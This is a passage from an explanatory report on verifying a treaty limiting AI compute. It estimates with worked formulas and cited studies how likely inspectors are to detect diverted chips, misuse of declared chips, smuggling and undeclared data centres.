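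Baker and colleagues propose a similar check for data centres, to guard against hidden rooms. The State might declare floor plans, server racks, transformers, cooling equipment and every network cable that leaves the building. Inspectors could then look for walls in the wrong place, and for cables or cooling pipes that lead somewhere the plans don't show.

A site's power supply would give inspectors a rough upper limit on the number of chips. Suppose a site has a 100-megawatt supply and 80,000 registered H100e. At the earlier figure of 10 megawatts per 10,000 H100e, the registered chips use 80 megawatts, which leaves enough for another 20,000 H100e. The spare capacity may be there for expansion, but inspectors would want to check what, if anything, it powers. A hidden room with 100 chips would draw only about 0.1 megawatts, so they would have to find it by inspecting the building.

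No detection probability for this check appears to have been published. The probability would depend mainly on how much of the building inspectors are allowed to enter. If they can enter a random 60% of the floor area and would recognise a hidden room when they reached it, they would have about a 0.6 probability of finding one small room, though the State would try to put that room in the other 40%.

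### Accounting for the work that chips do

Checks on chips and buildings leave the misuse route open. The main proposal for closing it is compute accounting, which resembles a financial audit. As Scher and Thiergart describe it, a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, the Inspectorate verifies the register, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation. (One chip-hour is one chip running for one hour.)

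A data centre with 20,000 H100 chips provides 14.4 million chip-hours in 30 days. At the speed assumed earlier, a training run of $10^{24}$ operations takes about 281,000 chip-hours, or 2% of that total. Inspectors would therefore have to account for more than 98% of the chip-hours to rule out such a run. If the limit were $10^{27}$ operations, they could tolerate much larger errors, because the whole site would need more than nineteen months to reach it.

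A dishonest State could hide work in several places in these accounts, for example by reporting running chips as idle. Power meters should reveal this if the hidden work is large, since busy chips draw more electricity. Power readings are much less useful for identifying what the work is, which Scher and Thiergart expect to be difficult against a well-resourced State.

The State could also exaggerate how much computing a permitted job needs. It might report that a job used 10,000 chips for a month when 8,000 would have been enough with good software, and run prohibited work on the other 2,000. The power readings would match the report. To catch this, inspectors need to know how efficiently the job could have run, and Baker and colleagues list modelling this as an unsolved problem. Network taps, which copy the data passing between chips, would provide separate evidence, because the hidden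 job would produce its own traffic.

The State could also describe a prohibited job as a permitted one. Inspectors can test for that by re-running a random sample of the declared work and comparing the results. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* sets out a draft design. Network taps compute digital fingerprints (hashes) of all the traffic entering and leaving a group of servers. The Inspectorate receives only the fingerprints, while the State keeps the data. Later the Inspectorate picks fingerprints at random, and the State has to enter the matching data into a secure facility, where each side's own computers repeat the work.

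If the data are missing or don't match the fingerprint, the State has failed the test. But if the repeated work gives a different result, the cause may be a false declaration or a technical fault, such as a flipped bit. Cankaya points out that a State could use this ambiguity to explain away real violations, while an Inspectorate that treated every fault as cheating would soon cause the agreement to collapse. The parties would have to measure the ordinary fault rate first, because it determines the false-alarm probability.

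The sampling formula applies here too, with jobs in place of chips. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) uses the same reasoning for customers checking that an AI provider did the work they paid for. If someone has altered 100 of 1,000 blocks of computation and the customer verifies 10 at random, the probability of finding at least one altered block is about 65%.

But re-running tests only the work the State has declared. If those declarations are honest and the prohibited job isn't among them, even re-running every declared job wouldn't reveal it, and detection would depend on the unexplained chip-hours.

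*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes another way to find undeclared training. Chips would store occasional snapshots of their work, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips in each monitoring period. Suppose that they sample $n$ of $N$ chips every $m$ days, that a prohibited run needs $H$ operations, and that each chip performs $a$ operations a day. A run lasting $T$ days occupies $H/(aT)$ chips and passes through $T/m$ rounds of sampling, so

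$$\beta \approx \left(1 - \frac{H}{aTN}\right)^{nT/m} \approx e^{-nH/(aNm)}.$$

The length of the run cancels out, because a State that uses fewer chips for longer is less likely to be caught in each inspection round but faces more rounds. For a million H100 chips and a run of $10^{25}$ operations, inspectors need to sample about 770 chips every 30 days to reach 95% detection. For a run of $10^{24}$ operations, they need to sample about 7,700. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* concludes that monitoring runs of $10^{25}$ operations or more would take an organisation about as large as the IAEA. To catch a run before it finishes, inspectors would plan for a fraction of $H$ and sample more chips.

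### Which methods inspectors could use now

Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if States let them in, according to Scher and Thiergart. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as deployable today, though it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Most of compute accounting is at an earlier stage:

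| Part | Available now | Still needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power measurement | Ordinary meters | Suitable secure sensors, and models of how much power each declared job should use |
| Network taps | Commercial parts, in Cankaya's view | Tested devices, and software that can confirm a cluster ran only the declared work |
| Re-running declared work | Limited methods for reproducing results | Computing clusters that both sides trust, and tests for jobs designed to fool a re-run |
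| Records kept by the chips | Security features on some recent chips | Features that can withstand tampering by a State |

Chip security has a poor record. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies for protected computing. They expect that, without substantial progress, States could circumvent both the on-chip and the external technical methods. They consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews closer to ready, but can't say how well these would work, because that depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

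For missing chips, then, an Inspectorate could calculate a detection probability now and defend most of its assumptions. For misuse, it could calculate the chance of selecting a false job but would have to guess the chance of recognising one. Repeated sampling may not help much with that. A disguise that fools one re-run will probably fool the next, so if $f$ is the share of declared jobs that are false and $q$ is the chance that re-running can expose the disguise at all,

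$$1-\beta \approx q\left[1-(1-f)^n\right].$$

If 10% of the jobs are false, 30 random re-runs include at least one false job with 96% probability. If $q$ is 0.5, the detection probability is 48%, and 300 re-runs would raise it only to 50%. The parties could estimate $q$ by hiring skilled teams to try to get prohibited jobs past a working system. Baker and colleagues list such tests among the work still to be done, so for now any figure for the misuse route should be a wide range.

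## Estimating detection in supply channels

The purchase and manufacture routes in the example use chips that were never on the register, so inspectors can't find them by sampling the register. They have to look in the supply channels, which are all the ways that chips or chip-making inputs reach a user.

### Few makers, many sellers

Inspectors would have very few places to watch at the manufacturing end. Koopmanschap and Barten point to ASML, which has a monopoly on the most advanced lithography machines, and to the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes almost all advanced logic chips (the chips that do the computing). TSMC also dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins a logic chip to its memory, and no competitor matches its scale or yield. The three makers of high-bandwidth memory are SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Inspectors at these companies' plants could count almost every frontier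 AI chip before it was sold.

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than rely on finding secret data centres, partly because this supply chain is narrow and partly because a search for one huge building could miss a State that links several ordinary ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think the parties could prevent uncontrolled acquisition today by tracking every new chip from the factory to a monitored facility and controlling transfers and chip plants. If that failed, the parties could halt production by closing only a handful of plants.

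Many more companies sell chips than make them. After leaving the factory, chips pass through server makers, distributors, cloud companies and brokers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chips smuggled to China, cites a 2024 Wall Street Journal investigation that found more than 70 distributors active on online marketplaces. The concentration of chip manufacturing therefore helps inspectors most in detecting unreported manufacture. It helps them detect unreported purchases only if someone tracks the chips after the maker sells them.

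### Drawing up a chip balance

A chip balance compares the number of chips a State should have with the number inspectors can locate. Inspectors take the opening stock $S$, add production $P$ and imports $I$, and subtract exports $X$ and retirements $R$. This gives the book stock. Subtracting the chips they have located, $L$, leaves the gap:

$$G = (S + P + I - X - R) - L.$$

The IAEA draws up the same kind of balance for nuclear material and calls the gap "material unaccounted for". Here is a balance for the State in the example, with invented figures:

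| Entry | H100e | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opening stock | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Production | + 300,000 | 5,000 |
| Imports | + 200,000 | 15,000 |
| Exports | − 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Retirements | − 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Chips located | − 1,310,000 | 10,000 |
| **Gap** | **90,000** | **about 30,000** |

The standard error of an entry is the typical size of the mistake in it. If the mistakes are independent, the standard error of the gap, $\sigma$, is the square root of the sum of the entries' squared standard errors, so the largest error matters most. Halving the error in the opening stock would reduce $\sigma$ from about 30,000 to 24,000, while removing the error in production would reduce it only to 29,000. In this example, inspectors would gain more from checking the original register than from adding staff at the chip plant.

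A gap of 90,000 might mean that the State has hidden chips or that the records are wrong. Suppose that record errors give a compliant State's gap a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The gap will then exceed $1.645\sigma$ only 5% of the time, so an Inspectorate that raises an alarm above that level has a false-alarm probability of 5%. If $\sigma$ is 30,000, the alarm level is about 49,000, and a gap of 90,000 is well above it. If $\sigma$ is 50,000, the level is about 82,000, and the same gap only just exceeds it.

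If the State diverts $M$ H100e that are still on the books, the average gap rises from zero to $M$ while the scatter stays the same. The detection probability is then

$$1-\beta = \Phi\!\left(\frac{M}{\sigma} - 1.645\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. For $M$ = 100,000 and $\sigma$ = 50,000, the term in brackets is 0.355 and the detection probability is 64%. Reducing $\sigma$ to 30,000 raises it to 95%.

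| H100e diverted | Detection, σ = 50,000 | Detection, σ = 30,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 64% | 95% |
| 50,000 | 26% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 7% | 9% |

For 10,000 H100e, the test does little better than an Inspectorate that raised alarms at random in 5% of cases.

These are also probabilities of detection when the books close, which may be too late. A run of $10^{27}$ operations would take the State in the example about 117 days, so it could divert chips in January and finish the run long before the books close at the end of December. Inspectors would need to close the books at least every quarter and receive the records promptly.

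### Random errors and bias

Since inspectors can count chips exactly, $\sigma$ mostly reflects missing or false records. A dealer might forget to report a sale, an operator might register a server twice, or a shipment might be in transit on the day the books close. If a record lists the wrong chip model, the conversion to H100e will be wrong too.

Some of these mistakes make the gap larger and others make it smaller, so they partly cancel out. Mistakes that all go in the same direction create a bias. Suppose that a State receives 10,000 shipments of 100 H100e each and that every shipment independently has a 1% chance of going unrecorded. On average, 10,000 H100e will be missing from the import records, with a standard deviation of about 1,000. An Inspectorate that put 1,000 into the formula as its standard error would overlook a bias ten times as large.

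If $b$ is the amount by which bias shifts the gap, the two probabilities become

$$1-\beta = \Phi\!\left(\frac{M+b}{\sigma} - 1.645\right), \qquad \alpha = \Phi\!\left(\frac{b}{\sigma} - 1.645\right).$$

Unrecorded imports that end up in declared data centres make the gap too small, because inspectors locate chips that aren't in the book stock. With $\sigma$ at 30,000, understating the gap by 50,000 cuts the chance of detecting a diversion of 100,000 from 95% to 51%. Unrecorded retirements make the gap too large. If the State has scrapped 50,000 H100e without removing them from the books, the false-alarm probability rises from 5% to 51%.

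A State that wants to cheat can bias the balance on purpose. It could report 100,000 H100e as scrapped and move them to an undeclared site, and the balance would show no gap. To detect this, inspectors would have to watch the chips being destroyed or check the remains.

An unreported purchase is even harder to detect. If neither the buyer nor the seller records the import, the chips are missing from both sides of the State's balance and $G$ doesn't change, so the import figure has to come from someone other than the State. Ideally, inspectors would draw up a worldwide balance starting at the chip plants, so that a chip sold through a front company would show up as missing from the last owner on record.

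The production figure needs an independent source too, and inspectors could get one from the plant's inputs. Suppose each chip uses six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and a plant receives 2.4 million stacks but reports making only 300,000 chips. Those chips account for 1.8 million stacks, which leaves enough for another 100,000 chips, although some of the remaining stacks may be in storage or in chips that failed testing. Inspectors would need to know the plant's usual scrap rate before they could treat the difference as evidence of undeclared production.

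### What existing records cover

Nobody has a worldwide register of AI chips. The closest public substitute is the Epoch AI count mentioned earlier, which leaves 4.5 million of 20.2 million frontier chips untraced. Koopmanschap and Barten divide these into 1.12 million attributed to China and 3.36 million with other owners, some of them smaller known companies and some unknown.

The remainder mostly reflects how little the public knows about smaller owners. Epoch AI infers the totals mainly from chip makers' revenue, average prices and disclosed volumes, divides them among the major owners, and puts the rest in a category called "Other". Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* acknowledges that it has no definitive breakdown of ownership. Many of the untraced chips may be in ordinary data centres whose owners are too small to be listed separately. But 100,000 chips would be only about 2% of the remainder,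 so the count can't rule out a hidden cluster of that size.

It also can't rule out hidden use of the 15.7 million chips that have a known owner. Epoch has matched far fewer chips to particular buildings, and a company may no longer have every chip it bought. Koopmanschap and Barten use the million or so chips they expect to stay untraced as a rough limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. That limit holds only if the owners still have the traced chips.

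According to press reports quoted by Epoch, the Singapore-based cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia catalogued servers and racks equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. This chip balance for a single company leaves a gap of about 50,000 chips, or 111,000 H100e by Epoch's estimate, which is more than the whole diversion in the example. The gap alone doesn't establish where the chips went, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

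Public figures are much too rough for the test described above. If Epoch's worldwide total had a standard error of 5% (an invented figure), $\sigma$ would be about a million chips. The test would then have a 6% chance of detecting 100,000 missing chips, barely above the false-alarm rate. An Inspectorate would need serial numbers and sales records from the companies.

### Estimates of smuggling

Most of the public evidence about secret purchases of AI chips comes from American export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Epoch used two methods to estimate how much compute smugglers had moved into China by the end of 2025.

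The first method starts with chips leaving legitimate channels. Epoch compiled allegations from indictments and press investigations, leaving out attempts that it knew had failed. The allegations cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the compute: the Megaspeed gap, and servers worth $2.5 billion that employees of the server maker Supermicro allegedly diverted. Epoch reduced the total to allow for false or overstated allegations, then scaled it up to account for undiscovered smuggling, assuming a detection rate with a median of about 25%. The resulting median estimate was 530,000 H100e.

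The second method starts with the market inside China. Epoch multiplied the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells, then added an allowance for buyers who don't use vendors. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 vendors, most of them selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. This method gave a median of about 700,000 H100e. Combining the two methods gave a median of 660,000 and a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That combined median would be roughly a third of China's AI compute.

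The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington, published an earlier estimate in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). It put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of around 140,000. Epoch's median for the same year is 169,000 chips. Epoch based its market method on the CNAS model and took several of its ranges from there, so the similarity is weaker confirmation than it would be if the estimates were independent.

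Dividing the alleged 282,000 H100e by the estimated 660,000 gives 43%, but this ratio is not a valid estimate of the detection probability for unreported purchases. It ranges from 18% to 97% over Epoch's 90% range, and it also has more basic problems.

The 282,000 figure rests largely on allegations that prosecutors have not proved in court, and some of the chips may never have reached China. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors explicitly claim that $510 million worth of servers, about a fifth of the total, reached China, though Epoch reads other passages of the indictment as implying that at least half did.

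The estimate of 660,000 for total smuggling also depends partly on the 282,000 in known cases. Epoch's first method estimates the total from known cases and an assumed detection rate, which is based partly on evidence about tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Dividing the known cases by the resulting total therefore partly recovers the assumed rate. Epoch is very unsure of that rate, giving a 90% range of 10–80% in the main text and 10–60% in a note. The market method doesn't use a detection rate, but it relies on similar press reporting and some of the same cases.

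The share of smuggled chips that investigators eventually learn about can exceed their chance of detecting a purchase in time. Epoch points out that catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier deals. Suppose a smuggler makes ten equal shipments and investigators have an independent 10% chance of noticing each one. They will notice at least one with probability $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%, and may then find records of all the others. If they always found these records, then across many such smugglers they would eventually learn about roughly 65% of the chips. But they would have only a 41% chance of noticing a given smuggler by the fifth shipment, and a 10% chance at the first.

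The estimates are still evidence that the purchase route is feasible. They mostly cover 2024 and 2025, a period as long as the 24 months the State in the example has, and even the low end of Epoch's range is almost three times the 100,000 H100e the State wants. A State under inspection would face different controls, and a government may hide purchases better than a private smuggler.

An Inspectorate could measure detection more directly by hiring people to attempt unreported purchases and recording how many attempts its staff notice in time. Early results would be rough. If staff noticed 12 of 20 attempts, the estimate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 36% to 81%. Informants could raise the probability of detection. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines collected from violators of American export controls.

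### Checking the location of chips

A location check could reveal that a chip has moved even if all its paperwork is in order. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* considers methods that measure signal delay the most promising. As Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, a trusted server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, and the chip sends back a reply that proves its identity. The server measures the time $t$ for the round trip. Since the signal can't travel faster than light, at speed $c$, the chip's distance $d$ from the server must satisfy

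$$d \le \frac{ct}{2}.$$

If a chip takes 10 milliseconds to reply to a server, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A slow network loosens this limit, but a State can't make a distant chip reply sooner than the speed of light allows. Developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that Nvidia could add it with only a firmware update, and that fewer than 500 servers could give good accuracy worldwide.

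The method still fails if a State extracts the chip's secret key, because another device near the server can then reply in the chip's place. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes recognising each chip by its hardware characteristics instead. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

The accuracy of location checks is a bigger limitation for an agreement on compute than for export controls. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that they are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is often enough to tell which country a chip is in. But an Inspectorate needs to know which building it is in, and a State could put its undeclared site a few miles from a declared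 data centre. Location checks also can't show who is using a chip, so they wouldn't detect prohibited work run on it remotely.

A State could also disconnect the chips from outside networks, and they would then never reply. Inspectors would have to treat a missing reply as a possible violation, which would cause false alarms. If 0.1% of a million compliant chips were offline on a given day, inspectors would have 1,000 missing replies to explain. One solution would be to require a licence before a chip can operate. Bill Foster, a member of the US House of Representatives, plans to introduce a bill along these lines, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

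Foster also says Nvidia representatives told him the company could do the tracking Congress is considering, though they put nothing in writing. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026.

Nvidia already offers a tool called Fleet Intelligence that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for American export audits. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require the tool for cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips. By Nvidia's count, the tool covers more than 100,000 processors, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch's worldwide total. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has given no start date and hasn't explained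 what will happen to providers that refuse. The tool also relies on signed reports that work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, so a State could avoid it by buying older ones.

Nvidia will continue to inspect some chips after delivery, but these inspections also have limits. One broker's $120 million order was large enough to require an on-site inspection by Nvidia staff, yet Epoch includes the order's 2,400 chips among the alleged diversions.

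As of early December 2026, US law does not yet require location checks. Congressional leaders have agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill, which still has to pass (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). The act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The version a House committee passed in March would accept "periodic" audits, without requiring them to be random or at short notice, and would give the department up to a year to impose the requirement (Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

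Even if Congress passes the act, it will apply only to chips that leave the United States. An Inspectorate for an agreement between the United States and China would also need to know about chips that stay in the United States and chips that China makes for itself.

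## Estimating detection of undeclared sites

In the example, diversion, purchase and manufacture all end at an undeclared site, so the chance of finding that site affects three of the State's four routes. This chance is also the hardest probability to estimate.

One difficulty is that no register lists the places where a State might put a secret site. At a declared data centre, inspectors can calculate a sample size because the register lists every chip they might check. If a small secret cluster could be in any of a million buildings, inspectors who entered 1,000 of them at random would have a 0.1% chance of finding it. They need evidence that points to particular buildings, and the detection probability depends on how good that evidence is.

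The other difficulty is that inspectors can't work out from past cases how often they miss well-hidden sites, because the sites they missed aren't in the record. Iraq's secret enrichment work entered the record only because inspectors gained new powers after the Gulf War.

Listner and colleagues suggest four methods of estimating the probability anyway, and offer them as a starting point for discussion.

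### Analogy and Bayesian updating

The simplest method borrows a figure from declared facilities. Listner and colleagues take 90% as the detection probability at a declared nuclear facility when inspectors use every available measure. They then assume the same 90% for undeclared facilities when inspectors use every measure that applies there, such as analysis of open sources. If inspectors use only a share $m$ of those measures, the probability falls in proportion:

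$$1-\beta = 0.9\,m.$$

Half of the measures would give 45%. Listner and colleagues concede that these numbers are practically impossible to check. There is also little reason to expect the two settings to match, since inspectors at a declared facility already know which building to enter.

The proportional rule is doubtful too. If the full set of measures consists of two equally good halves that work independently, and it misses 10% of violations, each half alone must miss $\sqrt{0.10}$, or about 32%. Half of the measures would then detect about 68% of violations, instead of the 45% that the rule gives.

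A second method uses Bayes' theorem to update the probability of a violation as evidence comes in. Let $A$ be the event that the State is running an undeclared site, $\bar{A}$ the event that it isn't, and $B$ the signs that analysts have observed. Then

$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{P(B \mid A)\,P(A)}{P(B \mid A)\,P(A) + P(B \mid \bar{A})\,P(\bar{A})}.$$

Analysts raise an alarm if the result exceeds a chosen level $T$. The detection probability is the chance that a real site would produce enough signs to push the result above $T$. Listner and colleagues would take $P(B \mid A)$ from the IAEA's Physical Model and ask experts for $P(B \mid \bar{A})$.

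Here is an example with invented numbers. Analysts look for two independent signs, an unusual cooling plant and an informant's report. Each has a 50% chance of appearing if there is a secret site and a 1% chance if there isn't. The alarm level $T$ is 50%. The result depends heavily on $P(A)$, the prior, which is the probability that analysts give to a secret site before they see any evidence:

| Signs observed | $P(A \mid B)$ with a 5% prior | $P(A \mid B)$ with a 1% prior |
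| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| One | 57% | 20% |
| Both | 99% | 96% |

With a 5% prior, either sign is enough for inspectors to raise the alarm, and they detect a real site with probability 75%. With a 1% prior, they need both signs, and the probability falls to 25%, although the site and the evidence are the same.

Listner and colleagues have no good source for the prior. To avoid discrimination, the Inspectorate would have to use the same prior for every State, which they admit hardly reflects reality.

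An Inspectorate could avoid this by choosing its false-alarm probability $\alpha$ first. If it raises the alarm whenever it sees either sign, $\alpha$ is about 2% and the detection probability is 75%, whatever the prior. But experts would still have to estimate how often each sign appears, and for AI compute they have no Physical Model to consult.

### Counting past cases

A third method is to count what happened in the past. If $H$ stands for a number of historical cases, the estimates are

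$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{H_{\text{undetected violation}}}{H_{\text{undetected violation}} + H_{\text{detected violation}}}, \qquad \hat{\alpha} = \frac{H_{\text{false alarm}}}{H_{\text{false alarm}} + H_{\text{compliance without alarm}}}.$$

Listner and colleagues like the simplicity of this method but object that there have been few violations to count. If inspectors had detected three of four known violations, the estimated detection probability would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 19% to 99%. Counting only cases from one State or of one kind of activity would widen the interval further.

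More data of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem, because the count of undetected violations includes only those that someone discovered later. Suppose inspectors detected nine violations and a defector revealed one more. The estimate of $\beta$ would be 10%, but if another ten violations never came to light, the true figure is 11 out of 20, or 55%. The estimate of $\alpha$ has the same flaw, since some of the years that inspectors count as compliant may have included undetected violations. For this reason, Epoch AI had to assume a detection rate for chip smuggling.

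Statisticians sometimes estimate uncounted cases by comparing two independent searches. Suppose one team searches a region with satellite images and finds 40 data centres, while another uses building permits and finds 30, and 24 sites are on both lists. The first team found 24 of the second team's 30 sites, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all the sites, there are 50 in total. The two teams found 46 different sites between them, so both missed about four.

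This works for data centres whose owners have no reason to hide them. But a State that hides a site from satellites will probably keep it out of the permit records too. Such a site is likely to be missing from both lists, so the calculation will underestimate how many sites remain undetected.

There are no violations to count yet for AI compute. An Inspectorate could start with a blind trial, in which analysts search a region without being told where its known data centres are. If they found 24 of 30, the estimated detection probability would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 61% to 92%. That would be optimistic for a secret site, because nobody was trying to hide the 30.

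### Errors at each stage of intelligence work

The fourth method treats detection as the output of a process that can fail at any stage. Listner and colleagues use the five stages of the intelligence cycle: planning what to look for, collecting information, processing it, analysing it and passing the result to the people who need it. If stage $j$ misses a violation with probability $\beta_j$ and the stages fail independently,

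$$\beta_{\text{total}} = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{5} (1-\beta_j).$$

Five stages that each miss 10% together miss $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41%, so the detection probability is 59%. Every stage has to succeed, so adding a stage can only lower the probability. The calculation for path coverage is the opposite, because detecting any one step is enough.

Listner and colleagues combine false-alarm probabilities with the same formula. If each stage has a 2% chance of causing a false alarm, the total chance is about 10%. That may be too pessimistic, since good analysts catch some of the collectors' errors.

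The method is useful for deciding what to improve. If collection misses 60% of secret sites and each of the other four stages misses 5%, the detection probability is 33%. Halving the errors in those four stages raises it only to 36%, while halving the error in collection raises it to 57%.

Someone still has to estimate the error at each stage, and Listner and colleagues say this is not easy for some stages. For a secret AI site, the error in collection depends mostly on what the site gives off that inspectors can notice, which depends on its size.

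### Signs of a site, by size

Koopmanschap and Barten look for the breaking point of each detection method, meaning the size of site below which it stops working. They trace how the signs of a data centre fade as it shrinks:

| Size | Power draw | Cooling equipment visible outside | What has similar equipment or power use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chiller plants | Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines draw similar power |
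| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of commercial buildings |

Cooling equipment is the clearest sign of an undeclared site. Operators find cooling towers economic only above about 5 to 10 megawatts, yet a site with 10,000 H100e fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A row of towers beside a small building is unusual enough to justify a closer look. A site with 100 H100e fits in a 12-metre container and has nothing distinctive on the outside.

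The breaking point for satellite images, about 10 megawatts or 10,000 H100e, comes from a classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every facility in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Four misses are weak evidence, since a classifier that missed only half of such sites would still miss all four about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

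Power records are less specific than images. A data centre draws a steady load day and night, which distinguishes it from most commercial buildings but not from many factories. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some of which draw up to 500 megawatts. One estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten puts the number of data centres worldwide at between 335 and 1,325 above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors could plausibly check every site above 10 megawatts. They would need electricity companies to cooperate, whereas they could use satellites without anyone's permission.

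Other methods help mainly once inspectors suspect a place. Seismic and acoustic sensors have to be near the site, so Koopmanschap and Barten regard them as a way to confirm suspicions, especially about an underground site. Monitoring internet traffic reveals little, because a training run's heavy traffic stays inside the building. Baker and colleagues suggest using the records of companies that supply data centres, since data centres contain many specialised parts besides chips. They also suggest following up news reports and social media posts with inspections.

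People may notice what instruments can't. If $k$ people know about a site and each has an independent probability $p$ of reporting it during the inspection period, the chance of at least one report is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If $p$ is 1% (an invented figure), a project that 200 people know about has an 87% chance of exposure, and one that ten people know about has a 10% chance. Small sites are therefore harder to discover through informants as well as from the air. The formula overstates the chance of exposure, though, because a State would choose staff it trusts and might punish anyone who talked.

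The breaking point also changes as chips improve. The equipment that satellites can see depends on a site's power draw. Scher and Thiergart cite a trend in which chips deliver about 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year. At that rate, a site drawing 10 megawatts would hold about 41,000 H100e after three years. An Inspectorate that kept the figure of 10,000 H100e would overestimate its chance of finding a site with 10,000 H100e.

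Public researchers have located only a small share of the world's AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has identified facilities holding 15% of the 20.2 million frontier chips, or about 3 million, although it has traced over three-quarters of the chips to an owner. Epoch found candidate facilities in public sources and confirmed details with permits, company documents and satellite images. It looked only for large facilities that it could verify from public sources, so the 15% isn't a detection probability. A search that also covered smaller sites would find more.

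### When the State hides the site

All of these breaking points assume that the State isn't hiding the site. But a State could disguise the building, generate its own power and limit the number of people who know about it. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that if a State did this, inspectors couldn't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100e, though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. They consider the possibilities very uncertain because there is little public research on concealment. The site in the worked example has 100,000 H100e, so its detection probability might be high if the State is careless but much lower if it takes these steps.

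A State could also split the compute among many small sites. Baker and colleagues warn that training spread over many clusters makes inspections harder. But each new site gives inspectors another chance to find something. Suppose inspectors have a 60% chance of finding one site with 100,000 H100e, and the State could instead use 100 sites with 1,000 H100e each. If inspectors have an independent 5% chance of finding each small site, they have a 99.4% chance of finding at least one. If the chance per site is 0.1%, their chance of finding at least one is only 9.5%. In this example, splitting lowers the State's risk of detection only if the chance per site is below about 0.9%.

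The arithmetic helps explain why researchers disagree about small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for them to become intractable, while *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concludes that an evader would be highly unlikely to keep a distributed operation secret against a combination of methods. Inspectors might have little hope of finding any particular small site and still find the network. Their chance of doing so depends mainly on how alike the sites are. If one disguise protects all of them, the 100 chances of detection aren't independent, and the true probability could be close to that for a single site.

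### Scores instead of probabilities

When the evidence is this thin, analysts can score how detectable a site is without stating a probability. Koopmanschap and Barten do something like this, rating how well each detection measure works at four sizes of site, with and without concealment.

An Inspectorate could extend the idea by giving each sign of a site a score from 0 (indistinguishable from its surroundings) to 3 (obvious). These scores are invented:

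| Size | Cooling | Power | People who know | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 H100e | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 100 H100e | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Experts can argue about these scores using engineering facts, such as whether a 1-megawatt site needs cooling towers, without guessing how often inspectors succeed. The scores are good enough to rank sites and to show which sign a better sensor would help detect.

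Scores can't replace probabilities in path analysis. A site with a score of 7 isn't seven times as likely to be found as one with a score of 1, and multiplying scores along a route gives a meaningless number. Adding them can also mislead, since one obvious sign may be enough to expose a site whose other signs all score 0. To calculate path coverage, analysts would have to convert each score into a range of probabilities, for instance 0.3 to 0.8 for a total of 7, and test those ranges in trials with deliberately hidden sites.

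### How much compute might stay hidden

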